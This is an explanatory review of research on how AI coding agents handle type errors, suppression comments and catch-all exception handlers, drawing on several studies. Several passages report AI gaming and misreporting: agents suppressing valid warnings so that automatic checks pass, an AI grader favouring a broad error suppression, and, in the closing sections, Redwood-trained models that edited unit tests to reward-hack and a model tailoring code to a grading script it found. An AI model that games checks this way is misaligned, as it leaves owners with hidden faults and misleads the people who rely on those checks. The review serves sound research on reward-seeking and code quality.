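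The study started with 33,596 pull requests from agents and 5,080 from people. Text patterns picked out those that changed a TypeScript file and mentioned or edited types, which left 1,083 from agents and 655 from people. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read the title, description and code changes of each one and decided whether it was really about types, and a second GPT-4o agent reviewed the decision. This left 545 pull requests from agents and 269 from people.

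Agent pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average and human ones 0.24 times, a ratio of nine. The effect size was modest, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation) of 0.32. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.92/0.32 = 6, nearly three times the agents' mean. Because a count can't fall below zero, a spread this wide suggests that a few pull requests added many and most added few or none. For example, if nine in ten agent pull requests added no `any` and the tenth added 22, the mean would be 2.2 and the standard deviation 6.6.

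A few extreme cases do not explain the whole difference, though. Lee and colleagues also ran a rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, and found that a difference this large would occur by chance about 2 times in 10 million.

Cursor added `any` 2.46 times for every time it removed it, and Codex 2.34 times, but Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it. Devin added the most in total, partly because it had more pull requests in the sample.

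Agents also used more non-null assertions and more type assertions, which declare that a value has a given type without checking it. But they used more of every advanced type construct that Lee and colleagues counted, including the sound ones. The agents averaged between 5.50 (Codex) and 6.74 (Claude Code) different constructs per pull request, compared with 2.66 for people, a difference with a Cohen's d of 1.45. If agents were only suppressing compiler errors, they would have little reason to write so many precise types.

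### Different projects and different tasks

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for pull request size, and a longer pull request has more places for an `any`. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that among merged pull requests in AIDev, with all languages included, the human ones typically changed more lines and touched more files. This makes size a less likely explanation for the agents' higher count.

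However, typical sizes can hide a few very large pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge report that human pull requests often involve more commits, but the paper's totals average about 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than 5 per human one. A small number of very large agent pull requests would explain both results. Those pull requests could also account for many of the added `any` types.

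The type-related pull requests may also differ from the rest. If those from agents contained more typed code, they would tend to contain more of everything, including `any`. Dividing the mean number of `any` additions by the mean number of different constructs roughly corrects for this, and reduces the ratio from nine to about four. A count of `any` per hundred type annotations would be much better, because the number of different constructs is a poor measure of the amount of typed code.

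The agents and people also worked on different projects. The 33,596 agent pull requests are the whole curated part of AIDev, not only its TypeScript part, as the counts in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) show. They come from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. The human ones come from projects with at least 500, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), by the dataset's makers, Li, Zhang and Hassan. More popular projects may well have stricter rules about `any`, which would lower the human count regardless of who wrote the code.

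The tasks also differed. In the earlier version of AIDev, new features made up 29% of human pull requests, 36% of Devin's, 42% of Cursor's and 50% of Claude Code's. New features need new type declarations, while version updates and build script changes may need none. Bug fixes made up 42% of Copilot's pull requests, the largest share of any agent. Copilot normally works on issues that maintainers assign to it, and some of those may have been requests to replace an `any`, which would explain why it removed so many.

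Another weakness is that the filter was checked against only 50 random TypeScript pull requests, which two researchers labelled by hand. The text patterns found 85% of the type-related ones and classified 74% correctly. The GPT-4o stage made no mistakes on what remained. Even if all 50 had reached that stage, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. Errors of that size could not produce a ninefold difference unless they affected the two groups very differently. The 15% that the patterns missed would be a bigger problem if agents and people describe their type changes differently.

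The human group may also include AI-written code. AIDev excludes pull requests by the five agents from that group, but a person may have used an autocomplete tool or pasted code from a chatbot. This would make the two groups more alike and the measured difference too small.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that all the agent pull requests are dated between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025, so the ratio of nine describes agents that are now more than a year old.

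### A puzzling acceptance rate

Lee and colleagues found that project maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related pull requests and only 25.3% of the human ones. They concluded that projects may be unintentionally accumulating technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. The human figure looks wrong, however, so the gap may not be good evidence that reviewers prefer code with more type escapes, which would be worrying.

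The table compares their acceptance rates with those reported by Li, Zhang and Hassan, who covered all kinds of tasks in the earlier version of the dataset.

| Who opened the pull request | Accepted, type-related TypeScript | Accepted, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Cursor | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| Claude Code | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Devin | 42.4% | 48.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 33.0% | 38.2% |
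| People | 25.3% | 76.8% |

The agents' rates are similar in both columns, but the human rate changes from the highest to the lowest. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes other studies that also found that maintainers accept agents' work less often. One of them compared pull requests made with Claude Code to others by the same people in the same projects.

Maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' type-related pull requests and 2.6% of the human ones. Another 72% of the human pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected, compared with 7% in Li, Zhang and Hassan's figures. Lee and colleagues do not explain why so many human pull requests were undecided. Among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted 91% of the human ones and 52% of the agents'.

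Their data may have lacked the outcome for many human pull requests. They started with 5,080, one fewer than the 5,081 merged human pull requests that Ogenrwot and Businge counted in AIDev. This may be a coincidence, but if the two sets are nearly the same, almost every human pull request in the comparison had been accepted, and 25.3% measures only how complete the records were.

An acceptance rate would be weak evidence of reviewers' standards anyway. A pull request by Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of the person who started the agent, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* explains, and that person may already have read the code. Li, Zhang and Hassan also found that 58% of agent pull requests and 75% of human ones had no explicit review.

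### Did an added `any` silence an error?

Lee and colleagues conclude that current agents "prioritize compilation success over long-term type soundness", but their evidence doesn't establish this. They counted the word `any` in code changes without compiling the code, so they don't know whether it removed an error that the compiler had reported or would have reported.

An agent may write `any` in new code before the compiler has reported anything, perhaps because it imitates human code, because the data really can take any form, or because working out the precise type would take longer. The agent hasn't silenced an error in this case, but it leaves later readers with the same gap in type checking as if it had.

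Researchers could replace each `any` the agent added with `unknown` and rerun the compiler. Both TypeScript types accept every value, but `unknown` requires a check before the program uses the value, so new errors would show where `any` had allowed an unchecked use. Researchers would also need the session record to learn whether the agent added `any` in response to an error.

The motive is plausible because many agents now run a type checker as they work. The developers of Pyrefly, a Python type checker, expect this to help an agent catch type errors earlier, check its fixes step by step and rely less on slow test runs. These benefits depend on the agent fixing the errors that the checker reports. If the agent only works until the error count is zero, it can also get there by adding an `any` or a suppression comment.

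*Mid-Harness* (2026) gives an example of an AI grader preferring a suppression. In its system, a model proposes several actions, and a verifier, also a language model, scores them. A test suite was failing because TypeScript reported an error in the path from which a test file imported a type, and the agent was not allowed to edit test files. One proposal configured the test tool to ignore that error code, and another tried to do the same with a setting that doesn't exist. The verifier gave the working suppression 9 and the broken one 3. Its reasoning described the task as suppressing this specific error and compared the proposals only by whether they would succeed.

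The suppression may have been reasonable there, because the error concerned the name of an import rather than a faulty value, and the agent could not change the import. But the setting applies to every test the tool compiles, so it would also hide the same error in other tests.

### No count of agents' suppression comments

No published study appears to have counted `# type: ignore`, `@ts-ignore`, `# noqa` or `eslint-disable` in agents' commits. Lee and colleagues counted TypeScript language constructs, not comments to the compiler. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports a broader measure by the software analytics company GitClear, which covers error-catching blocks and similar code but not suppression comments.

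A count would also need a human baseline, because people suppress many warnings. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 suppressed warnings from the linter Pylint in 46 popular Python projects, or about 1.1 per thousand lines and one for every six files. The most common reasons included false alarms, misleading messages and unsuitable settings. Many suppressions concerned coding conventions, including 639 for names that broke Pylint's naming rules.

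In ten of those projects, Hu and colleagues compared each suppression with the warnings that Pylint would otherwise give, and 50.8% of the suppressions hid nothing. In many such cases a programmer had fixed the problem and left the comment behind. A simple count of suppressions would therefore be a poor measure of how many errors an agent had silenced. To measure that, researchers would have to remove each comment and run the checker again.

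A suppression comment that hides no warning now can hide one later. Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions through the projects' histories and found that 59 had probably hidden later warnings by accident, at least 184 warnings in total. Six of the 59 had suppressed nothing before that. A comment that covers a whole file or class is particularly likely to hide later warnings because it also applies to code added after it.

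### Deciding first whether a warning is real

If an agent may never suppress a warning, it has to change correct code whenever the checker is wrong. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a case from a Java game server. SonarQube, a tool that looks for bugs and poor style, reported that a private field was unused and should be removed. But a library generated code that used the field, so removing it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube no longer gives this false alarm.

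Their system, CodeCureAgent, therefore separates the decision about a warning from the response to it. An agent based on GPT-4.1 mini first reads the rule's documentation and the surrounding code, and searches for other places that use the same names. It then answers three questions, with reasons:

1. Does the rule really apply here?
2. Might the developer have broken it on purpose?
3. Could someone fix it without breaking anything?

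The agent then decides whether the warning is real or false. If it decides the warning is real, a repair agent tries to fix the code. If it decides the warning is false, the repair agent may only suppress it. The repair agent is instructed to prefer a `//NOSONAR` comment on the affected line to an annotation on a method or class, because an annotation could hide later warnings. However, the comment also hides every other SonarQube warning on that line.

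In one case, a method called another with the two arguments in reverse order. The agent checked how the project used both methods and found that the reversal was intended, because one method returns the opposite comparison of the other. It suppressed the warning with a comment, followed by the explanation "Intentional param inversion".

Each change then has to pass three automatic checks. The project must build, a new scan must show that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and all the tests must pass. If a check fails, the agent sees why and tries again.

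Joos and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. Most of the warnings were about code style and maintainability, and 9.2% were about bugs. One of the researchers then read the results for 291 warnings, each from a different rule.

| Agent's verdict | Warnings | Passed all three checks | Read by hand | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, so repair | 696 | 665 (95.6%) | 191 | 186 (97.4%) |
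| False, so suppress | 304 | 303 (99.7%) | 100 | 81 (81.0%) |

The suppressions passed the automatic checks more often than the repairs did, but they were also more often based on a wrong verdict. Of the 100 suppressions the researcher read, 19 hid a valid warning. The sample contained 205 valid warnings, so the agent hid about 9% of them. This rate may not hold for all 1,000 warnings, because the sample gave rare rules the same weight as common ones.

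The three checks could not have caught these mistakes. A suppression comment doesn't affect the build or the tests, and it makes the warning disappear, which is what the scan checks for. An agent that suppressed all 1,000 warnings would have passed nearly every time. Only the verdict prevents this, and it comes from the same language model that writes the suppression.

The checks did help with repairs. Joos and colleagues estimated that without any checks, the system would have let through 249 changes that fail at least one of them. With only the build check, it would have let through 123, and with the build check and the scan, 9. These figures cover only failed checks, so they don't include wrongly suppressed warnings.

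The researcher could find out what had gone wrong because the agent had written down its reasons. There were 24 wrong verdicts in all, the 19 above and 5 in which the agent mistook a false alarm for a real fault. In 11 of the 24, the agent ignored evidence it had already collected. In another 11, it had too little information, usually because the rule's documentation was vague.

Joos and colleagues regard a wrong suppression as a safer mistake than a wrong repair, because it leaves the program's behavior unchanged while a wrong repair may break the program. But a wrong suppression also hides a valid warning that used to appear in every scan, leaving the project's owner worse off than before the agent started.

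A real repair can also involve loosening a limit. One warning concerned a program that unpacked compressed files without limiting their size, so a small malicious file could expand until it exhausted the computer's memory or disk. The agent added limits on the size and the compression ratio. Two tests failed because they exceeded the ratio limit, so the agent raised it until they passed. This was probably the right response, since the tests represented normal use. But the checks don't show that the new limit is low enough to stop an attack.

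### Suppressing an error without changing the program

*AGENTICTYPER* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system that adds type information to old JavaScript projects and has a different rule for suppression. The owners of these projects want fewer errors but cannot risk a change in behaviour. Such projects often lack good tests, so running the tests wouldn't reveal every change.

AgenticTyper writes types in comments, which JavaScript ignores at runtime. After each edit, it compiles the code and compares the output with that of the original version. If anything that affects the running program has changed, the agent gets an alert. Deleting a line, adding a fallback value or hiding a type error behind a try/catch block that swallows the exception would all trigger it.

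When the agent cannot resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it must leave the code alone and insert the comment `@ts-expect-error`. If the error points to a bug, the agent marks it for a person to review. If the code is valid but TypeScript cannot describe it, the agent adds a neutral explanation. Unlike `@ts-ignore`, `@ts-expect-error` causes an error when the line below it no longer has one. Someone who fixes the bug therefore learns that the comment should be removed, which prevents the kind of leftover that made up half of the suppressions Hu and colleagues studied.

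Pohle tested the system on two private projects of 75,000 and 6,000 lines, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten agents in parallel. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Project | Type errors at the start | Necessary suppressions | Avoidable suppressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 570 | 327 | 26 |
| Smaller | 63 | 56 | 0 |
| Both | 633 | 383 | 26 |

The agents cleared all 633 errors in 20 minutes for about 25 dollars, without changing the programs' behaviour. An experienced developer had needed a full working day. But the agents often suppressed errors instead of fixing them, inserting 409 suppressions in total. That doesn't mean 409 of the original errors remain, since one comment can cover several errors and a new type can reveal others. The compiler's clean report at the end mostly shows that each error now has either a type or a suppression comment.

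The 26 avoidable suppressions mostly came from agents that did not trace an error to its source. Sometimes an agent suppressed the same bug everywhere the program used a faulty value, instead of once where the value originated. Pohle does not report how many of the 383 necessary suppressions marked bugs rather than valid code, which the owner would need to know to judge how much work remained.

Comparing compiled output would also miss a type error that an agent hid by giving a value the type `any`, because type comments have no effect on the running program. No suppression comment would mark the error either. Pohle does not report a count of `any`, but plans to measure how much of the code has types and whether they are correct.

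Pohle has so far tested only the first of three planned phases, which uses the mildest type checks. The euro function would not cause an error in that phase, because TypeScript checks for missing values only under stricter settings. Those settings come in the third phase. Repairs in that phase often have to change the program, as the line that throws an error for a missing rate does. The comparison would flag every such repair, so Pohle plans to rely on new tests or manual checks then.

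### When someone can check a suppression

The error rates of the two systems measure different things. Joos and colleagues count a mistake when CodeCureAgent suppresses a warning about a real bug, but Pohle counts the suppression as necessary when AgenticTyper does the same and marks the line as a bug it isn't allowed to fix. A `//NOSONAR` comment added after a wrong verdict marks the warning as false, whereas an owner who reads AgenticTyper's comment learns that the bug still needs fixing.

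| | CodeCureAgent | AgenticTyper |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression allowed if | the agent judges the warning false | a repair would change the program's behaviour |
| Independent test of that condition | none | partial: the compiled output must stay the same |
| Usual scope | one line, all warnings | one line, all type errors |
| Report when no longer needed | no | yes |

Neither system independently tests whether the suppression was justified. AgenticTyper's comparison stops an agent from changing the program, but it cannot show whether a harmless type annotation would have solved the problem. A person had to find the 26 cases in which a better answer existed, as well as CodeCureAgent's 19 wrong verdicts. Linter settings can forbid suppressions or require a reason for them, but they can check only that a reason is given.

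Reviewers can keep up with the suppressions because both systems separate them from repairs. In CodeCureAgent's results, 95% of the changes for supposed false alarms affected a single line. A reviewer could read those 304 changes before the 696 repairs, and would find the least reliable verdicts there. An added `any`, as in the pull requests that Lee and colleagues studied, looks the same whether it was a considered choice or hides an error, so the reviewer has to work out the right type to tell them apart.

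Hu and colleagues found that programmers usually remove a suppression within a few months or leave it in the code for a long time. AgenticTyper's 383 necessary suppressions would all have appeared within about 20 minutes, and the bugs they hide stay in the program until someone fixes them.

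## Catch-all handlers in commits written with AI

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI coding tools had added 41,374 catch-all handlers to public projects on GitHub. This "broad exception handling" was the most common problem in the study, at 8.5% of all problems found. Liu and colleagues did not make the same count for human programmers, and nobody seems to have counted the suppression comments in agents' commits. Several other studies found that models handle too few errors rather than too many.

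### How the handlers were counted

A commit is a saved set of changes to a code base, and many AI tools leave a signature in the ones they help write. Liu and colleagues looked for these signatures in the account login, the author's name, the author's email address and the "Co-authored-by" lines of the commit message. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026, kept projects with at least 100 stars and scanned each project's full history. Their final dataset has 302,579 commits from 6,299 projects, all made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. Two of the researchers checked 100 commits by hand. They could verify 99, and all 99 were attributed to the right tool.

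They ran linters and a security scanner on the files each commit changed, before and after the commit, leaving out test files. They counted a warning as introduced only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed, so an old handler that merely moved down the file did not count.

For example, in ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote lines that load a metadata file, followed by `except: pass`, a catch-all handler that does nothing. If the file was damaged, the program would continue without the data and without reporting the error. The project fixed this within hours, in a commit whose title mentions review comments from an account called cubic-dev-ai.

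All 41,374 handlers were in Python, where they made up 14.9% of the issues. A JavaScript or TypeScript catch block always catches everything, so a linter has no narrower form to recommend. The count therefore leaves out swallowed exceptions in those two languages.

Only 25,740 commits, about one in twelve, introduced any code smell, a category that includes broad handlers. At least 91% of the commits therefore added no broad handler, and those that did added at least 1.6 on average. The share that added one is probably higher among commits that changed Python files, but the paper does not report it.

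Nor does it report broad handlers by tool. The rates below cover all types of issue.

| Tool | Commits | Commits that introduced an issue | Issues per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 |
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 |

Liu and colleagues caution that people may use the tools for different work, which could explain some of these differences.

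They also tracked 464,900 issues to the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% remained. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that projects tend to remove an issue early or not at all. An issue also counted as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file. If broad handlers survived at the average rate, about 9,400 would remain. The actual number may well be higher, because a swallowed exception gives nobody a reason to look for the handler.

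### What the count means without a human baseline

Liu and colleagues say they left out a human comparison because they could not build a reliable one. Programmers often use AI without leaving a trace in the project's history, and commits with an AI signature may include human edits.

The figures work out to about 14 broad handlers per 100 commits. The AI tools would have nearly tripled the rate if people working on the same projects added 5 per 100 commits, but lowered it if people added 20. The 8.5% share doesn't show whether the tools raised or lowered the rate either, because it depends on how many unused variables and other faults they left.

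The count also covers only additions. Across all types of code smell, the AI commits removed 439,817 and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. The paper does not break down the removals by type, so these commits may have removed more broad handlers than they added.

Some of the 41,374 handlers are surely legitimate, such as those in the outermost layer of a web server. The paper does not separate handlers that log the error from those that return a fallback or do nothing.

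People wrote bad handlers before they had AI tools. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (2017) searched 16 open-source projects for 19 bad practices in exception handling. Every project contained some of them, and each of the 19 appeared in at least one project.

Code from before a project's first known AI commit may provide a usable baseline. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found AI-written code through comments in which programmers credited a tool such as ChatGPT. They compared it with earlier code of similar length, in the same language and from the same project. Across more than 50 measures of the code itself, the two groups differed only slightly. Running Pylint's check for broad handlers on pairs like these would supply the missing comparison.

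Another study compared how projects changed after adopting Cursor with how other projects changed over the same period. Linter warnings rose substantially after adoption and stayed high, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality. This is better evidence that an AI tool can increase warnings, but it covers warnings in general rather than catch-all handlers.

### Evidence that points the other way

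*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares about 507,000 Python and Java functions from GitHub with versions that ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote from a short description of the function. It concludes that improper exception handling was characteristic of the human code.

That conclusion combines three different faults:

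- In Java, 9,749 human-written handlers caught a generic exception. This was among the five most common defects for people but not for any of the models.
- In Python, people raised a new exception inside a handler 10,108 times without linking it to the original. This makes the cause harder to trace, but it doesn't swallow the error.
- A security scanner found 13,157 places where human-written Python failed to check for unusual conditions, compared with 1,539 for ChatGPT and 8,214 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Here the handling is missing, which is the opposite of a catch-all handler.

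Only the Java figure concerns catch-all handlers, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), an extended version of the study, lists the five most common defects for each model. The fifth most common Java defect occurred about 7,000 times for ChatGPT, 9,000 for DeepSeek-Coder and 6,000 for Qwen2.5-Coder, so each model could have written nearly that many generic handlers without the defect appearing on its list.

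The models also wrote shorter Java functions, averaging between 6.8 and 9.0 lines, compared with 14.1 for people. At those lengths, people wrote about 3.1 generic handlers per thousand lines, and the models wrote at most about 3.5 (ChatGPT), 5.3 (DeepSeek-Coder) and 4.0 (Qwen2.5-Coder). Any of the three could therefore have written more generic handlers per line than people did.

DeepSeek-Coder's Java code also contained about 14,000 calls that print an exception's trace. Programmers usually put such a call in a catch block, and the program then often continues without handling the error. In C, many functions report an error through their return value, and the model's code left that value unchecked 17,010 times.

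Improta and colleagues suggest that the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and edge cases. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the functions' length and branching rather than from a count of error handlers.

*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) counts how many AI-written scripts include error handling. GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku each wrote 150 Python scripts for safety calculations on building sites, such as whether a trench needs a shield. Error handling appeared in 3.3% of GPT-4o-Mini's scripts, 21.3% of Gemini's and 23.3% of Claude's.

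The instructions help to explain these low rates. They prohibited user input in the scripts and required the models to write any missing values into the code. The grader, another language model, checked for try/except blocks that would prevent crashes from unexpected user input, which these scripts did not take. All three models were also small, inexpensive versions.

The scripts often failed silently even when no handler suppressed an error. Of the 384 that ran to the end, 45.3% applied the safety rules incorrectly. GPT-4o-Mini used the least error handling and had the highest rate of these silent failures, 56.3%. A wrong formula raises no exception, so removing every catch-all handler from these scripts would have exposed few of the mistakes.

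*From Misuse to Mastery* (2023), an older study, found a similar lack of handling. ChatGPT left exception handling incomplete in 81 of 92 programming tasks. It used try-catch in only 5, and the study classed those uses as abuse.

### How both can be true

| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | five AI tools, 2024 to 2026 | commits to real projects | broad handlers added in Python | 41,374, the most common issue |
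| Cotroneo and colleagues | three models, the oldest from 2023 | single functions | generic handlers in Java | 9,749 by people, outside each model's top five |
| Uddin | three small models | short scripts with fixed inputs | any error handling | 3.3% to 23.3% of scripts |
| *From Misuse to Mastery* | ChatGPT in 2023 | 92 programming tasks | incomplete handling | 81 tasks |

The tasks gave the models different reasons to write a handler, because a script with fixed inputs has little that can fail, while a commit to a real project may involve files, databases and network requests. Pylint's results fit this explanation. It flagged broad handlers more often than any other Python issue in the commits, but in the single functions they were not among the five most common defects for people or any model. The tools behind the commits were also newer, so the studies can't separate the effect of the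 model from that of the task.

A program can also have both too much error handling and too little. If an agent wraps the whole euro function in `except Exception` and returns 0, a linter would flag the handler as too broad, and a reviewer would complain that the program still doesn't properly handle a missing exchange rate. This would count as excessive handling in the first study in the table and might count as incomplete handling in the last.

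### Did reinforcement learning cause it?

Karpathy (2025) complained that models guard against exceptions "in any infinitesimally likely case", and jokingly asked readers to sign a petition for better rewards. He then posted a parody of an agent dividing one number by another. The posts contain no measurements, but several people replied with similar experiences. One had seen models insert fake values so that a function could never fail. Another welcomed the defensive style of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because earlier versions had swallowed so many exceptions.

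*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* also criticizes needless checks for whether an attribute exists and default values for entries that should always be present, and it blames training that penalizes crashes. Pylint's rule for broad handlers would miss both patterns, so the count of 41,374 may understate the habit the post describes.

The timing gives this explanation some support. In August 2024, Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly achieved "production-grade actual RL" on a language model in an open domain (quoted in Willison (2024)). He dates the rise of training on checkable rewards to 2025, and the ChatGPT code with few try-catch statements predates that change. But over the same years, models also went from writing single functions to working on whole projects, where they encounter more errors. There are at least four other explanations.

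A model may be imitating careless handlers in human-written code, such as tutorials and beginners' programs. DeepSeek-Coder provides some evidence for this. Cotroneo and colleagues say it was trained on a large body of code and then on examples of instructions, and they don't mention reinforcement learning. It still produced the 14,000 printed traces. If newer models do this more than older ones, imitation doesn't easily explain the increase unless the code they learned from also changed.

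Many models also train on a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. Karpathy called this "just a vibe check" in 2024, because it rewards what looks good to raters rather than what solves the problem. A rater who reads a program without running it may see a handler as a sign of care, since the problems it causes appear only when something fails later. Training on human preferences is also reinforcement learning, so Karpathy could be right to blame reinforcement learning even if the graders that run tests are harmless. In that case, developers would have to change what raters see, because repairing the test graders would not help.

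Prompts can affect how heavily a model guards its code. Users and companies often ask for robust code, and a model may respond by guarding every line. One reply to Karpathy asked to see the prompt behind his example. The models in Uddin's study were told to fill in missing values, and they invented data in 78% of their scripts. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes research that linked a model's tendency to write particular code smells to the prompt's format and the model's size and design.

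A coding agent may catch an exception because it can't see the running system. The owner of the shop may know that the rates file always includes the pound, but an agent that sees only the function doesn't know this and can't ask the person who maintains the file. Catching the exception hedges against that unknown. Even a model with no bias from training might do it, and so might a person who knew as little about the system.

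These explanations are compatible. A model could learn to write catch-all handlers from human code, then use them more often because raters like them, code containing them passes tests, and people seem to request them in prompts.

Tests often accept a handler without checking it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that no test ran 81.0% of the 1,356 lines that agents had added inside try-catch blocks in Python. In Java, the figure was 86.0% of only 43 lines. If training tests have similar gaps, they would rarely penalize a handler for giving the wrong response. They would also rarely reward it for preventing a crash, the effect that *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* relies on.

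### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Developers save copies of a model during training. Researchers could give the same ordinary programming tasks to copies of one model saved before reinforcement learning, after training on human preferences, and after training on tests. The earliest copy may not follow instructions, so each task could be to complete a function that a person had started.

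| Explanation | When needless handlers should become common | What should make them rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Human code | before any reinforcement learning | different code to learn from |
| Human raters | after training on preferences | showing raters what happens when the code fails |
| Rewards for passing tests | after training on tests | tests that cause faults on purpose |
| Prompts | at any stage, if the prompt asks for robust code | a neutral prompt |
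| No view of the running system | at any stage, where code depends on unseen data | access to the real data and logs |

The researchers should count needless handlers per thousand lines, since later copies of the model may write longer programs. If the rate went from 4 before reinforcement learning to 5 after training on preferences and 12 after training on tests, the training on tests would be the most likely cause. Rates of 11, 12 and 12 would suggest that the habit came from human code. Repeating the tasks with different prompts, and with and without access to a running system, would test the last two explanations.

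No published study appears to have made this comparison. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers part of it by training the same starting model with weak tests and with stricter ones. Under the weak tests, the amount of reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat during training, so the model does not seem to have learned to exploit them. The paper repeats the experiment with two other models, but each has only about a billion parameters, and larger models may find more to exploit. Counting the catch-all handlers in programs written by both trained versions of the model would show whether weak tests encourage them.

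*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and includes try/except among its style choices. But it tests whether the model follows what it believes a grader wants, not how often the model adds needless handlers on its own.

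## Does a model write try/except because it thinks the grader likes it?

A model may write error handlers out of habit or because it expects a grader to reward them. Changing the model's beliefs about graders should affect its code only in the second case. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI published an experiment that changed these beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tested three coding style choices, including one between try/except with a fallback and code that fails fast.

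### A habit or a belief

Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, illustrates the distinction with an AI that picks up trash. If picking up trash earns a reward, training strengthens whatever made the AI do it when trash was near, even if the AI has no idea of reward. A reward-seeking AI instead favours whichever action it believes will earn a high reward, so a new belief about what earns reward can change what it does.

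Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its actions. The grader may score the model in training, test it later or monitor it in use. In one transcript they chose as an illustration, a model added an unrelated string-parsing pattern to its code because a grading script in its sandbox checked for that pattern.

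A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want will usually write the same code, because graders mostly reward what developers want. To tell them apart, researchers have to create cases where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

### Planting opposite beliefs

In the euro example, the two styles of error handling might look like this:

```python
def rate_defensive(currency, rates):
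    try:
        return rates[currency]
    except KeyError:
        return 0.0

def rate_fail_fast(currency, rates):
    assert currency in rates, f"No rate for {currency}"
    return rates[currency]
```

The experiment compared them in four steps:

1. The researchers described a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader prefers try/except, and another in which users of language models prefer assertions. They also described the two opposite worlds.
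2. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents covered what the grader or the users preferred, but not how AI models behaved, so that a model couldn't simply imitate them.
3. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers try/except and users prefer assertions. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
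4. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers recorded which style each program used.

The documents include a second authority because a model may otherwise assume that the grader and the user have the same preferences. In early trials, the documents gave only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European law on coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and followed it. When the documents give users and the grader opposite preferences, the model cannot please both.

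The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here f is a style such as try/except, and ¬f is its alternative. G is the grader, D is the other authority, and their subscripts show the style each prefers. R is the share of programs that use f. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

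Suppose 270 of 300 programs use try/except when the grader is said to prefer it, and 180 of 300 do when users are said to prefer it. The odds are 270/30 = 9 and 180/120 = 1.5, so the gap is ln 9 − ln 1.5 ≈ 1.79. The researchers in effect add one imaginary program of each style to both counts, because a rate of 0% or 100% would otherwise give an infinite result. That reduces the gap to 1.77.

Log-odds give more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 97% to 99% and a rise from 50% to 75% each add about 1.1 to the log-odds, although the first is only 6 more programs out of 300 and the second is 75 more.

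### Results for try/except alone

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version's try/except gap was largest in favour of the authority it was trained to please. The version trained to please users was less reliable on the other three tests, where it favoured users over the grader only for try/except, and only on two of the three.

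The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had read that the leadership wanted try/except. In one transcript, it was asked to replace "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences. Little can fail in that task, but the model planned separate handlers for the input type, the list elements and the replacement, plus a fallback for anything else. It reasoned that it wanted to make OpenAI's chief executive proud. Karpathy complained about this kind of overguarded code, but here the researchers had deliberately given the model its reason for writing it.

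They also tested two models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, both had learned to edit the unit tests. On short tasks, each hacking version showed a larger gap in the grader's favour than its original model for all three styles, including try/except.

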